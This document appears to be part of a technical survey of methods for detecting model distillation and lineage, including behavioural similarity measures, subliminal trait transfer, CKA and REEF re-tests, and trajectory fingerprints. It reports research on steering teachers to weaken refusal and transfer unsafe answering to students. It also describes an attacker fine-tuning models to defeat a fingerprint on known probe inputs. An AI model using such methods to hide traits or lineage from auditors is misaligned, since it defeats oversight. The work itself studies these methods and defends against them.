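A student model's movement towards a suspected teacher is weak evidence if the student also moved towards other models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *When Agents Look the Same*, using models that handle customer-service requests with tools. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 200 task records from Claude Sonnet 4.5, then measured its similarity to Claude and to R1, which was not used in the training.

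One measure, graph edit distance, treats each sequence of tool calls as a network and counts the changes needed to turn one network into another. The researchers converted this count to a similarity score. Their own measure, action graph similarity, is designed to exclude what the task requires. If every successful model calls a cancellation tool to cancel a flight, that call can't show which model learned from which. The measure compares optional calls, such as looking up a reservation a second time, and how models tend to order calls and reuse results. For a third measure, a language model rated the similarity of the wording from 1 to 5.

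| Measure | Towards Claude (teacher) | Towards R1 (control) | Extra movement towards teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action graph similarity | 0.59 to 0.72 (+0.13) | 0.64 to 0.59 (−0.05) | 0.18 |
| Graph edit similarity | 0.42 to 0.65 (+0.23) | 0.39 to 0.59 (+0.20) | 0.03 |
| Wording | 2.03 to 3.39 (+1.36) | 2.00 to 2.81 (+0.81) | 0.55 |

Graph edit similarity to Claude rose by more than action graph similarity did, but the control shows that almost none of its rise was specific to Claude. The student probably became better at the tasks, and good agents make many of the same calls. An auditor who looked only at the column for Claude would mistake graph edit similarity for the stronger evidence.

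Even action graph similarity partly reflects general improvement. Its component for reusing tool results showed the student becoming more similar to both Claude (by 0.27) and R1 (by 0.16), while the other two components showed it becoming less similar to R1. The experiment had only one student, one teacher and one control, so it illustrates the need for a control better than it establishes the measure's reliability.

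The same argument weakens the study's best-known result. Moonshot's Kimi-K2 in thinking mode scored 82.7% for action graph similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost as high as Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 at 83.0%. Yang and colleagues interpret this as inheritance, partly because Kimi-K2 resembled Claude more than it resembled GPT-5. But they compared finished models and had no earlier Kimi checkpoint from which to measure change. Without thinking, Kimi-K2 scored only 77.9%, below GPT-4.1 (79.5%) and Zhipu's GLM-4.6 (80.3%).

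Controls also help interpret statistical significance. OpenAI's o1 uses unusual typographical characters, and Rawat and colleagues measured how much worse a model predicted o1's text when plain codes replaced those characters. Predictions worsened by 0.057 to 0.073 in four students of o1. The decline was smaller, at most 0.037, but still statistically significant in three Gemma 3 models that the researchers did not expect to be students of o1. If they had relied on significance alone, they would have counted all seven models as students of o1.

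### Control students and the rate of transfer

Researchers can measure how much of a behaviour transfers by comparing the suspect with a control student, trained in the same way but on data from a source without the trait. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured this for a readiness to answer harmful requests.

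They weakened refusal in two teachers, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, by steering their activations away from a refusal direction. Students from the same base models trained on the steered teachers' answers to harmless prompts, while control students trained on answers from the unsteered teachers. The researchers then gave every model 100 harmful requests and calculated

*transfer ratio = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (steered teacher's rate − unsteered teacher's rate)*

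where each rate is the percentage of unsafe answers. A ratio of 0 means no transfer and 1 means full transfer.

With the strongest steering, the Qwen teacher gave unsafe answers to 92% of requests and its student to 60%. The unsteered teacher's rate was 4% and the control student's was 6%, so the ratio of the student's increase to the teacher's was (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61. Weaker steering gave lower ratios, down to 0.32 when the teacher's rate was 23%.

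Llama students seemed to have a threshold. When the teacher answered 45% of harmful requests unsafely, its student did so for only 5%, a ratio of 0.07. When the teacher's rate reached 94%, the student's rose to 25%, a ratio of 0.25. At the strongest setting the ratio was 0.32, although 19% of that teacher's answers were incoherent.

A ratio is unreliable when the teacher has barely changed. At the weakest setting, the rates for the Qwen teacher and student were each one point above their controls, so a difference of one answer produced a ratio of 1.00. Konig and colleagues also did not test steering in random directions, so some of the loss of safety might come from training on any disturbed teacher. They removed only repetitive or failed answers from the training data, so the rest may have contained visible signs of the teacher's change.

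### Distillation inference from query logs

A company that suspects a customer of distilling its model may have logs of the customer's queries. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, use such logs to estimate how often a model would be wrongly identified as distilled. For 500 logged questions, they collected the teacher's written reasoning and trained 50 models to reproduce it. They trained another 50 on reference answers to the same questions, without using the teacher. The company can then compare the suspected model's predictions of the teacher's reasoning with those of both groups.

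The p-value comes from counting how many of the 50 independent models match the teacher at least as closely as the suspect does. If none do, it is (0 + 1)/(50 + 1), or about 0.02. The test flagged every distilled suspect at that level and no independent ones. On a single question, a distilled model outscored an independent one only about 67% of the time, but combining all 500 questions separated the two groups completely.

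Chen and Du tested only one main pairing, a Qwen teacher with Llama-3.2-3B suspects. The suspects used the same training procedure as the comparison models, which an auditor of a real company could not assume. The models in the control group learned from reference answers instead of another model's reasoning, so the test may partly detect training on written-out reasoning in general. A control group taught by a different reasoning model would show how much of the signal is specific to the suspected teacher.

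### Open-weight students without a reference checkpoint

When a student's weights are public, an auditor can use them to design informative inputs. In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to produce images that a student classifies confidently. They then compared the student's outputs on these images with the outputs of each candidate teacher, which they could get through an ordinary API. With 100 images, they identified the right teacher out of four candidates for 87% to 89% of small-image classifiers, and out of three candidates for 75% to 79% of ImageNet classifiers. For ten public text-to-image models, they used an empty prompt instead. Using the better of their two scores, they identified the right teacher every time with 50 or more generated images.

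This method doesn't use an earlier checkpoint, so it can miss weak distillation. Shi and colleagues varied the weight that the student's training gave to matching the teacher rather than the correct labels. When that weight was below half, the student's outputs could be as close to those of an independently trained model with the student's architecture as to the teacher's. An auditor who compares only the finished models then has no reason to suspect the teacher.

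### Attribution after further training

Developers often continue training a model after distilling it, and an auditor may see only the text that the final version produces. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCOUT, a method designed for this situation. SCOUT replaces each word with a part-of-speech tag, counts sequences of three to five tags, and builds an average profile for each candidate teacher. It then checks whether the student is unusually close to one candidate, using the other candidates' closeness to that candidate as a control.

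SCOUT was tested on 12 public models that other groups had built by further training two of DeepSeek's R1 students. It traced all 12 to R1 on each of four prompt sets and correctly found no sign of R1 in the two original base models. In a separate test on newly distilled students, it detected 18 of 19 trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation, with no false positives when the true teacher was missing.

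SCOUT detects a writing style, which a student can inherit without the teacher's other traits. Its accuracy drops sharply when the list of candidate teachers includes models closely related to the true one. Jang and colleagues found that enough later fine-tuning can erase the signal, so a negative result does not rule out that a developer used the teacher.

### Traits that nobody has named

The methods above look for a known teacher or a known behaviour. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (October 2026), Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues proposed a way to find a subliminally transferred trait without naming it first. They measure every change in the weights from the base model instead of comparing outputs.

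One teacher generates several datasets on different tasks, and each dataset is used to fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model. The method assumes that the trait changes the weights in much the same way each time, while the skills a student learns vary with the task. If *Δⱼ* is the weight change from dataset *j*, *Δ̄* is the average change and *S* is the matrix of variances and covariances across datasets, the estimated trait direction is

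*û = S⁻¹Δ̄*, scaled to length 1

In effect, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose a trait contributes 1 unit on average with a variance of 0.1, and a coding skill contributes 5 units with a variance of 10, so the plain average points mostly towards coding. After the division, the trait has a weight of 10 and coding has a weight of 0.5.

Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with animal preferences and ten tasks, including number sequences, lists of minerals and news summaries. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the student trained on the tenth. For each task they evaluated, they found a removal strength that eliminated the preference without harming task performance.

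To identify the trait, they subtracted far more of the direction than was needed to cancel it. At about five to eight times the cancelling amount, the model mentioned the animal even in answers to unrelated questions. It also mentioned the animal when asked for its least favourite, so this method reveals the trait's subject more clearly than the model's attitude to it.

The procedure always returns a direction, even if there is no trait, so the auditor still has to examine what the direction does. The procedure has been tested only on one model, with low-rank updates and traits produced by the same system prompt across tasks. A trait that appears only in certain situations might violate the consistency assumption. The auditor also needs several datasets from the teacher, so a single finished student is not enough.

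### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the student | Access to the teacher | Reference or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues | Probabilities for text written by others | Text, preferably with reasoning | Earlier checkpoint |
| Yang and colleagues, controlled test | Tool calls and replies | Tool calls and replies | Earlier checkpoint and another teacher |
| Konig and colleagues | Answers to harmful requests | Control of its activations | Control student |
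| Chen and Du | Next-token probabilities or top choices | Reasoning and query logs | 50 distilled and 50 independent models |
| Shi and colleagues | Weights | Outputs through an API | Other candidate teachers |
| Jang and colleagues | Text | Text | Other candidate teachers |
| Egan and colleagues | Weights of several students | Several generated datasets | Base model |

### The reply from defenders of activation measures

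Defenders of activation measures can reply that outputs show only what the chosen prompts bring out. Egan and colleagues make a similar point about unknown traits, which an auditor has no reason to test for. A student's hidden layers may also contain knowledge that does not appear in its outputs, as in the digit classifiers with a replaced class head.

The choice of prompts affects teacher identification too. When Jang and colleagues applied the reference-based likelihood method to the 12 descendants of R1's students, it traced all of them to R1 on mathematics prompts. It traced none on one set of conversation prompts and four on the other.

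Activation measures also depend on probe inputs, so this objection applies to them too. Shi and colleagues tried CKA on the outputs of small-image classifiers. It identified the teacher about half the time on filtered random noise and 82% of the time on their synthetic images.

The objection about missing references is stronger. If the only available reference checkpoint already includes the distillation, subtracting it removes the evidence. With such a reference, the likelihood method traced only 3 of the 12 descendants to R1, even on mathematics prompts. A poorly matched reference can be just as harmful. For Llama students taught by GPT-OSS-120B, Rawat and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 100% to zero when they replaced an instruction-tuned reference with the base model from the same family.

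Some models have no suitable reference. For GPT-OSS, the researchers had to use GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model. R1 and an early version of Alibaba's QwQ ranked highest, but both may have learned from o1, so the ranking does not identify a teacher. Comparing activations directly requires access to the internals of both models, but not an earlier checkpoint.

### Applying the reference idea to CKA

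An auditor could measure CKA between student and teacher, subtract the CKA between the student's earlier checkpoint and the teacher, and repeat the calculation for a control teacher. It is unclear whether this would detect inheritance in real models, but the two-feature example suggests that it would have difficulty detecting small traits.

Suppose the base model has only the large language feature, so its activation matrix is *[10u, 0]*, and the teacher has added the owl feature to make *[10u, v]*. CKA between them is 0.99995. If the student also learns the owl feature, its CKA with the teacher rises to 1. If it learns the question feature instead, giving *[10u, w]*, CKA falls to 0.9999. CKA moves in the right direction in both cases, but only by 0.00005, which ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide.

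It would be better to subtract the base model's activations from the teacher's and the student's before computing CKA. The teacher's change from the base is *[0, v]*, and the student's is either *[0, v]* or *[0, w]*. CKA between the changes is 1 if the student learned the owl feature and 0 if it learned the question feature. The teacher and student could have different bases, as long as the auditor had both, because CKA does not require matching neurons between models.

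Real fine-tuning changes many features at once, so a large change unrelated to the trait could dominate this score too. A control student would help show how much of the similarity comes from fine-tuning in general.

CKA at a given layer also cannot detect a trait that shifts the layer's activations by the same amount on every probe input, because centring subtracts each column's mean and so removes the shift. The steering-vector experiments suggest that some subliminal traits work largely through such a shift. The cosine used in those experiments avoids this problem because it involves no centring, and for models with a common base it already measures activations as changes from a reference model.

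## Do the scores separate derived models from unrelated ones?

A high similarity score is evidence of lineage only if unrelated models score lower. They did in the original REEF experiments, where models derived from Llama-2-7B had a CKA of about 0.96 with it, averaged over many layers, compared with about 0.24 for unrelated models. But later tests on other models have found unrelated pairs that score between 0.6 and 0.8, as high as some derived models.

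*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* examines three possible causes. Too few probe inputs may inflate CKA. Models with similar architectures may process inputs in similar ways even before training. Or training may lead separately built models to similar representations.

### Inflation from too few inputs

CKA compares two tables of dot products, each with one row and one column per probe input. Each table's diagonal holds every input's dot product with itself, which is always positive, so the diagonals of any two tables agree to some extent even if the models have nothing in common.

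To see how much this matters, suppose that both models have *d* neurons and that every activation is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. For *n* inputs:

- Each diagonal entry is a sum of *d* squares, so it is about *d*.
- Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of *d* products. It averages 0, and its square averages *d*.

The numerator of CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. The *n* diagonal positions contribute about *nd²*. The off-diagonal entries of the two tables are independent, so their products average 0. The denominator is the sum of squared entries in one table, since both tables have the same typical size. The diagonal contributes about *nd²* to this sum, and the other entries contribute about *n²d*. Therefore

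*CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n)*

Centring changes both sums slightly but not their ratio. With 8,192 neurons and 200 inputs, the formula gives 0.976, which matches the researchers' simulation. REEF also uses 200 inputs, and for a layer of 4,096 neurons the formula gives 0.953. An auditor who wanted random activations from 8,192 neurons to score only 0.05 would need about 156,000 inputs.

Debiased CKA solves the problem by leaving out the diagonals. Let *K* and *L* be the two tables with their diagonals set to zero, and let *rᵢ* and *sᵢ* be the sums of row *i* in each. The estimator is

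*H(K, L) = [Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σᵢ rᵢ)(Σᵢ sᵢ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σᵢ rᵢsᵢ / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))*

*debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L))*

The first term in *H* measures how well the off-diagonal entries agree. The other two terms do the centring without using the diagonals. In the simulation with 8,192 neurons and 200 inputs, this estimator reduced the score from 0.976 to 0.001.

The inflation is usually much smaller for real models, because a few directions hold most of a layer's variance. If the directions have variances *λ₁, λ₂, …*, the same derivation gives *D / (D + n)*, where

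*D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²*

is the effective number of directions. It equals *d* if all the variances are equal, but it is only 1.02 for the teacher in the two-feature example. A layer of 4,096 neurons with an effective 20 directions would give unrelated models a score of about 0.09 on 200 inputs, not 0.953. When the researchers applied REEF to a pool of 14 language models, debiasing lowered the average score of unrelated pairs only from 0.718 to 0.646. Most of the similarity between unrelated models therefore has some other cause.

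### Models with random weights

All the models in these tests are Transformers, so their similar architectures alone might produce high scores. To check this, the researchers replaced all the weights with random numbers in seven models that do not derive from one another (Falcon3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-1.7B). They then ran 200 TruthfulQA inputs through each model and computed debiased CKA from the last token's activations.

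The average score between untrained models was 0.46, and most pairs fell between 0.31 and 0.54. Because these models had learned nothing, the similarity must come from the way Transformers combine tokens or from the inputs. In any of these models, two questions that share many words start with partly the same values, and a random network probably preserves some of that overlap. The average may therefore overstate the effect of architecture. It is still a useful baseline for an auditor using similar inputs, because many pairs of untrained models reach a debiased score of 0.4 or higher.

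### Convergence during training

With their trained weights restored, the same seven models averaged 0.69, and no pair scored below 0.61. The highest score, 0.798, was between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, which come from the same developer and probably shared much of their training data. But Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, from different companies, scored 0.774.

Training therefore makes unrelated models more alike. The researchers suggest that this is because the models learn similar tasks from similar text, which is plausible, but the experiment does not show whether the data or the training objective matters more. It also does not show that the models represent most features similarly. High-variance features can still dominate linear CKA after debiasing, so a score of 0.69 could reflect close similarity in a few of those features, such as the length or format of a question, and little similarity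 in the rest.

### Families of vision models

Vision researchers have tested more measures on this problem. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared 35 image models, all pre-trained on the ImageNet-1k dataset. They put two models in the same family if their architecture type and training type both matched. For each measure, they calculated *d′*, which is the average score within families minus the average score between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores.

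RSA separated the families best, with a *d′* of 3.95, followed by linear CKA at 3.91. Procrustes alignment reached 2.96, PWCCA 1.55 and SVCCA 1.02. The pattern was similar on three other image collections.

CKA's good result here does not show that it can detect copied weights, because most members of a family have no weights in common. For example, the family of convolutional networks trained with labels includes AlexNet and several sizes of ResNet, each of which started from its own random weights. An auditor looking for copied weights would want such pairs to score low. A high *d′* shows that a measure responds strongly to architecture and training method, which are likely sources of false alarms. On the GPT-2 benchmark with known ancestry, SVCCA did better than CKA.

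A single threshold also works less well than these averages suggest. In *Measuring the Measures* (2025), an earlier version of the study, Wu, Saha and colleagues pooled the pairs from all the families and calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen pair from the same family scores higher than a randomly chosen pair from two different families. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. RSA had an AUC of 0.926. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a *d′* of 3.95 would give an AUC of about 0.997, so the lower figure probably means that different families need different thresholds.

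### The choice of probe inputs

Scores between unrelated models also depend heavily on the probe inputs. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) reports that when the images cover many categories, CKA mostly measures whether two models separate the categories in the same way. Any competent classifier does this, whatever its origin. Using only pictures of dog breeds removed this shared structure and exposed differences between architectures.

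A diverse test set can raise the scores of unrelated models by giving them easy distinctions to agree on. This complicates the usual advice to test on varied data. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), for example, recommends making the dataset as diverse as possible, with both natural and controlled stimuli, and holding out some categories to check that the result generalises. An auditor could compute one score on a broad set and another on a narrow one, and compare each with the scores that models known to be unrelated get on the same set.

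Language models show the same sensitivity. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) used REEF to compare Llama-2-7B with seven unrelated models, using 200 inputs from each of five datasets. The last column shows how many of the seven scored 0.5 or higher. REEF treats a pair that scores below 0.5 as unrelated.

| Probe inputs | Subject | Range of scores | Unrelated models at 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
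| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.19 to 0.24 | 0 of 7 |
| ConfAIde | Privacy | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0 of 7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety | 0.43 to 0.52 | 2 of 7 |
| ToxiGen | Statements about minority groups | 0.47 to 0.64 | 6 of 7 |
| SST2 | Film reviews | 0.59 to 0.68 | 7 of 7 |

The models were the same in every row, so someone accusing the developer of Pythia-6.9B of copying Llama-2-7B could cite a score of 0.68 on SST2, and the developer could reply with 0.23 on TruthfulQA. To prevent this, the parties would have to agree on the probe inputs before anyone computed a score.

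### Re-tests of REEF

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* reports the most damaging re-test of REEF. Its test set has eight versions of each of seven models, including fine-tuned, merged, distilled and quantised (stored with lower-precision weights) versions. The sources are the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model, giving 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. In these tests, a model trained on another model's outputs counts as a relative of its base model, not of its teacher.

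All 672 unrelated pairs scored above 0.5, so REEF wrongly classified them all as related. The table compares REEF with AttnDiff and the two weight comparisons from the original REEF experiments, one of which is robust to shuffling. The plain weight cosine cannot handle quantised models, so its row excludes them.

| Method | Average for related pairs | Average for unrelated pairs | Related pairs correct at 0.5 | Unrelated pairs correct at 0.5 |
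|---|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |
| AttnDiff | 0.988 | 0.751 | 100% | 28.6% |
| Weight cosine | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% |
| Shuffle-resistant weight measure | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 100% |

A higher threshold would remove some but not all of the false alarms, because the two groups overlap. In the smaller pool of 14 models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base had a debiased score of 0.685 with the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B-Base, but only 0.674 with its instruction-tuned version.

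REEF ranks related pairs above unrelated ones much better than its results at a threshold of 0.5 suggest. On LeafBench, a benchmark built from seven base models and their derivatives, Zhang, Xu and Zheng found an AUC of 0.878. With a threshold that limited false alarms to 1% of unrelated pairs, REEF detected 62.7% of related ones. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same figures from a separate test on LeafBench models, with an AUC of 0.896 and a detection rate of 63.4%.

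The shuffle-resistant weight measure did better than REEF on LeafBench, with an AUC of 0.987 and a detection rate of 88.8%. SELF, which compares singular values and eigenvalues computed from the attention weights, had an AUC of 0.986 and a detection rate of 97.9%. An auditor who can run REEF also has the weights that these two methods need, so REEF is hard to recommend as the only test.

REEF did better in a test that involved ranking possible parents. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) compared each of 22 models whose direct parents are publicly documented with up to 19 candidates. REEF's AUC for separating true parents from all the wrong candidates was 0.951, and it was 0.968 when the wrong candidates came only from other families. But REEF ranked the true parent first in only 15 of the 22 cases, and among the top three in 21. Because it separated different families so well,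 many of the models it wrongly ranked first were probably close relatives of the true parent. REEF can therefore be good at finding the right family but unreliable at identifying which member a developer started from.

The new method in the same paper ranked the true parent first all 22 times without using any activations. It makes small changes to multiple-choice prompts, such as extra spaces or a different label, and compares how two models' answer probabilities shift. The result depends somewhat on the settings. With 30 selected prompts instead of 25, the method got 20 of the 22 right.

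An earlier re-test also suggests that the scores do not separate derived models from unrelated ones, though it gives no numerical scores. Wu, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification*, used REEF to compare Llama-3.2-3B with a fine-tuned derivative, a smaller Llama and an unrelated Qwen model. The three grids of layer-by-layer scores looked almost the same. Wu, Zhao and Wang attributed this to safetensors, the file format that stored the models. This is unlikely, because a file format should not affect activations if the program loads the weights correctly. The later results suggest a simpler explanation, that unrelated language models score highly on CKA.

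### Why unrelated models first scored 0.24

The original average of 0.24 for unrelated models comes from comparisons with Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA. *SELF* also reports low scores with the same source model and dataset, so the original result seems reproducible. The re-test that found an average of 0.728 also used TruthfulQA, but its seven families did not include Llama-2-7B.

Llama-2-7B may therefore be unusual. Mistral-7B scored only 0.20 with it on TruthfulQA, but 0.77 with Llama-3.1-8B. If Llama-2-7B responds unusually to these questions, a threshold chosen for it would not work for other models. The newer models may also resemble one another more because their training data overlap more.

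Another possible explanation is scaling. When Zeng and colleagues reproduced REEF, they divided each neuron's activations by their standard deviation, which they describe as REEF's own convention. The CKA formula in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* doesn't include this step. In the two-feature example, this division halved CKA. If unrelated language models are similar mainly in a few large features, the division would lower their scores in the same way.

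The existing results cannot separate these explanations, because the tests differ in both models and procedure. An easy test would be to score Llama-2-7B and the seven newer families on the same 200 inputs, with and without the division.

### Pruned models

The two sets of scores for pruned models show that procedure matters, because both compare the same suspects with the same source model. Sheared-LLaMA is a version of Llama-2-7B pruned to two sizes, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The table shows each size just after pruning, after further training, and after additional fine-tuning on conversations.

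| Model | Original REEF score | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, just pruned | 0.9368 | 0.6742 |
| 1.3B, further training | 0.9676 | 0.5726 |
| 1.3B, fine-tuned on conversations | 0.9710 | 0.4235 |
| 2.7B, just pruned | 0.9278 | 0.6310 |
| 2.7B, further training | 0.9701 | 0.6741 |
| 2.7B, fine-tuned on conversations | 0.9991 | 0.9992 |

In the original experiments, all six derived models scored above 0.92. In the re-test, five of them scored between 0.42 and 0.67, below the average of 0.728 for unrelated pairs in the same study. A threshold high enough to exclude most unrelated models would therefore have missed these five.

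Scaling could explain part of the difference. The two teams may also have used different TruthfulQA questions, or matched layers differently for models with fewer layers. The re-test scores are erratic. Fine-tuning on conversations raised the larger model's score from 0.67 to 0.9992 but lowered the smaller model's from 0.57 to 0.42. Such light training is unlikely to have changed most of a layer's features that much. A few neurons with very large activations could produce changes this large, because they would dominate CKA if nobody had scaled them down.

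The two studies agree about models fine-tuned without pruning, with all six fine-tuned derivatives of Llama-2-7B scoring above 0.99 in both. The re-test also supports the later, higher figures for plain weight comparison, with a weight cosine of 0.9996 for WizardMath and 0.5081 for Llemma.

Shuffling the neurons again defeated the weight cosine but not REEF, and the shuffle-resistant weight measure stayed at 1.

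### How often an alarm is right

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but most alarms can still be wrong if few of the suspects are derived models. Suppose an auditor screens 10,000 models for copies of one source, and 1 in 100 is really derived from it. With REEF's results on LeafBench:

- Of the 100 derived models, the test flags about 63 and misses about 37.
- Of the 9,900 unrelated models, it flags 1%, or 99.

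The auditor gets about 162 alarms, of which only 63, or 39%, are right. In general, if *p* is the share of suspects that are derived, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)*

Even with SELF's 97.9% detection rate and the same false alarm rate, only 50% of flagged models would be derived. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 86% if REEF still detected 62.7% of derived models, which is unlikely.

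A positive result from REEF is more reliable when other evidence already suggests that a particular model is a copy. If leaked documents or matching weights had already made copying 50% likely, a positive result would be correct about 98% of the time. REEF is therefore better suited to checking a specific accusation than to searching a public collection of models for copies.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the auditor knows which threshold gives 1% false alarms. A threshold of 0.5 gave no false alarms for Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA and a false-alarm rate of 100% for seven other families. An auditor would have to set the threshold using many unrelated models of similar size and age to the suspect. Measuring a rate as low as 1% requires at least several hundred unrelated pairs.

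### Trajectory fingerprints

The paper with the most damaging re-test proposes comparing how activations change from layer to layer, instead of comparing them at one layer. Two unrelated models might reach similar representations through different changes across layers, while a derived model probably keeps its source's pattern of changes because it keeps most of its source's weights.

Let *hₗ* be the last token's activations after *l* layers, with *h₀* as the starting values. For each probe input and each layer, the method records three numbers:

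- the size of the layer's change relative to its input, *‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖*
- the difference between this number and the one for the previous layer
- the total distance from the starting values, *‖hₗ₊₁ − h₀‖*

The method then subtracts the average over all inputs at each layer and puts the three numbers on a common scale. To compare two models, it matches layers by relative depth, takes the cosine between the models' three numbers for each input, and averages the results. Shuffling the neurons has no effect, because all three numbers depend only on lengths.

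On the same collection of 56 models, related pairs averaged 0.887 and unrelated pairs 0.248, and a threshold of 0.5 classified every pair correctly. The six versions of Sheared-LLaMA scored between 0.88 and 0.9996 against Llama-2-7B.

The researchers also tried to defeat the method by fine-tuning two models to lower their similarity to the originals. This worked easily on the attacker's own probe inputs, where the score fell towards −1, but the score stayed above 0.5 on a set the attacker had not seen. The protection therefore depends on keeping the auditor's probe inputs secret, which conflicts with agreeing on them in advance. An auditor could resolve this by giving the inputs to a neutral third party before the dispute.

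These results are better than REEF's, but they come from the paper that introduced the method. REEF's first results also showed a wide gap between derived and unrelated models, but the gap narrowed when other researchers tested different models and inputs.

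## Do the scores respond to differences in behaviour?

Ding and colleagues raised this question in 2021 because the common measures disagreed on basic matters such as which layers of two networks are most alike. They borrowed two criteria from statistical testing. A measure is sensitive if its score responds to changes that affect what a network does, and specific if its score is unaffected by changes that don't. An insensitive measure can give a high score to a student that lacks its teacher's trait, and a non-specific one can give a low score to two models that behave alike.

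### Deleted directions and random seeds

The sensitivity test used the last layer of BERT base, a small language model with 768 neurons per layer. The researchers deleted directions from the layer's activations, starting with those of lowest variance, and compared what was left with the original. They also trained a linear probe on the remaining activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. With nothing deleted, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

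They counted the deletions as detected once the distance from the original exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

| Measure | Directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA detected the deletions, only about 23 directions were left and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. CKA missed the earlier deletions because it weights directions by variance, and the lowest-variance directions were deleted first. A probe measures what information a layer contains, though, not how the model behaves.

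PWCCA did best on this test but failed the test of specificity, which assumes that two networks are essentially the same if only their random seeds differ. PWCCA placed layer 7 of one BERT model further from layer 7 of a second model than from any other layer of the first. CKA correctly placed the second model's layer 7 closer than layers 4 and 10 of the first. Procrustes distance could distinguish layers only when they were four or five layers apart.

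For an auditor investigating lineage, PWCCA's strong reaction to the seed could be an advantage, because models trained from different seeds share no weights.

### Ranking models by behaviour

Ding and colleagues then replaced these intuitive tests with a benchmark:

1. Collect a set of models or layers that differ in some known way.
2. Measure one behaviour or ability for each, such as accuracy on a task.
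3. Take the most accurate one as the reference.
4. Check whether those further from the reference in representation are also further from it in accuracy, using a rank correlation.

A correlation of 1 means that the two orderings agree perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| What varies | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Film reviews (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
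| Pretraining seed and deleted directions | Film reviews (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The third row is the most relevant to inherited behaviour. It covers 100 copies of one BERT model, each fine-tuned with a different seed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test questions. On pairs where the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it, their accuracy ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. All three measures detected some of this difference, even though they were computed from activations on ordinary questions.

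The signal is too weak to judge a single model. The study also includes Kendall's *τ*, another rank correlation. If there are no ties, a measure puts two randomly chosen models in the right order with probability (1 + *τ*)/2. For the misleading sentence pairs, this probability is 66% for CKA and 71% for PWCCA, compared with 50% by chance.

Every measure failed on the set in the last two rows, which covers 100 smaller BERT models made by combining ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds. On numerical reasoning, the success rate was 54% for CKA and 51% for PWCCA. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little between these models, or that differences from pretraining and fine-tuning are hard to account for together. Results were equally poor for image classifiers tested on corrupted pictures, with correlations of about 0.05.

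### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde and colleagues extended this approach in *ReSi*, which applies six tests to 24 measures. No measure was best overall. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for networks that process graphs.

The two tests that concern behaviour use ten models that differ only in their training seeds. They check whether the pairs with lower similarity scores, among the 45 possible pairs, also differ more in accuracy or in the probabilities they give to each answer. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) uses the same tests to evaluate two new measures, AD-CKA and AD-DistCorr, which combine several layers of each model before comparing the models.

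The table shows correlations for models that classify film reviews. Distance correlation resembles CKA but uses distances between inputs instead of dot products. Jaccard similarity checks whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both models.

| Measure | Output differences, BERT | Output differences, SmolLM2 | Accuracy differences, BERT | Accuracy differences, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
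| Linear CKA | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.06 | 0.48 |
| Distance correlation | 0.51 | 0.57 | −0.10 | 0.49 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.14 | 0.46 |
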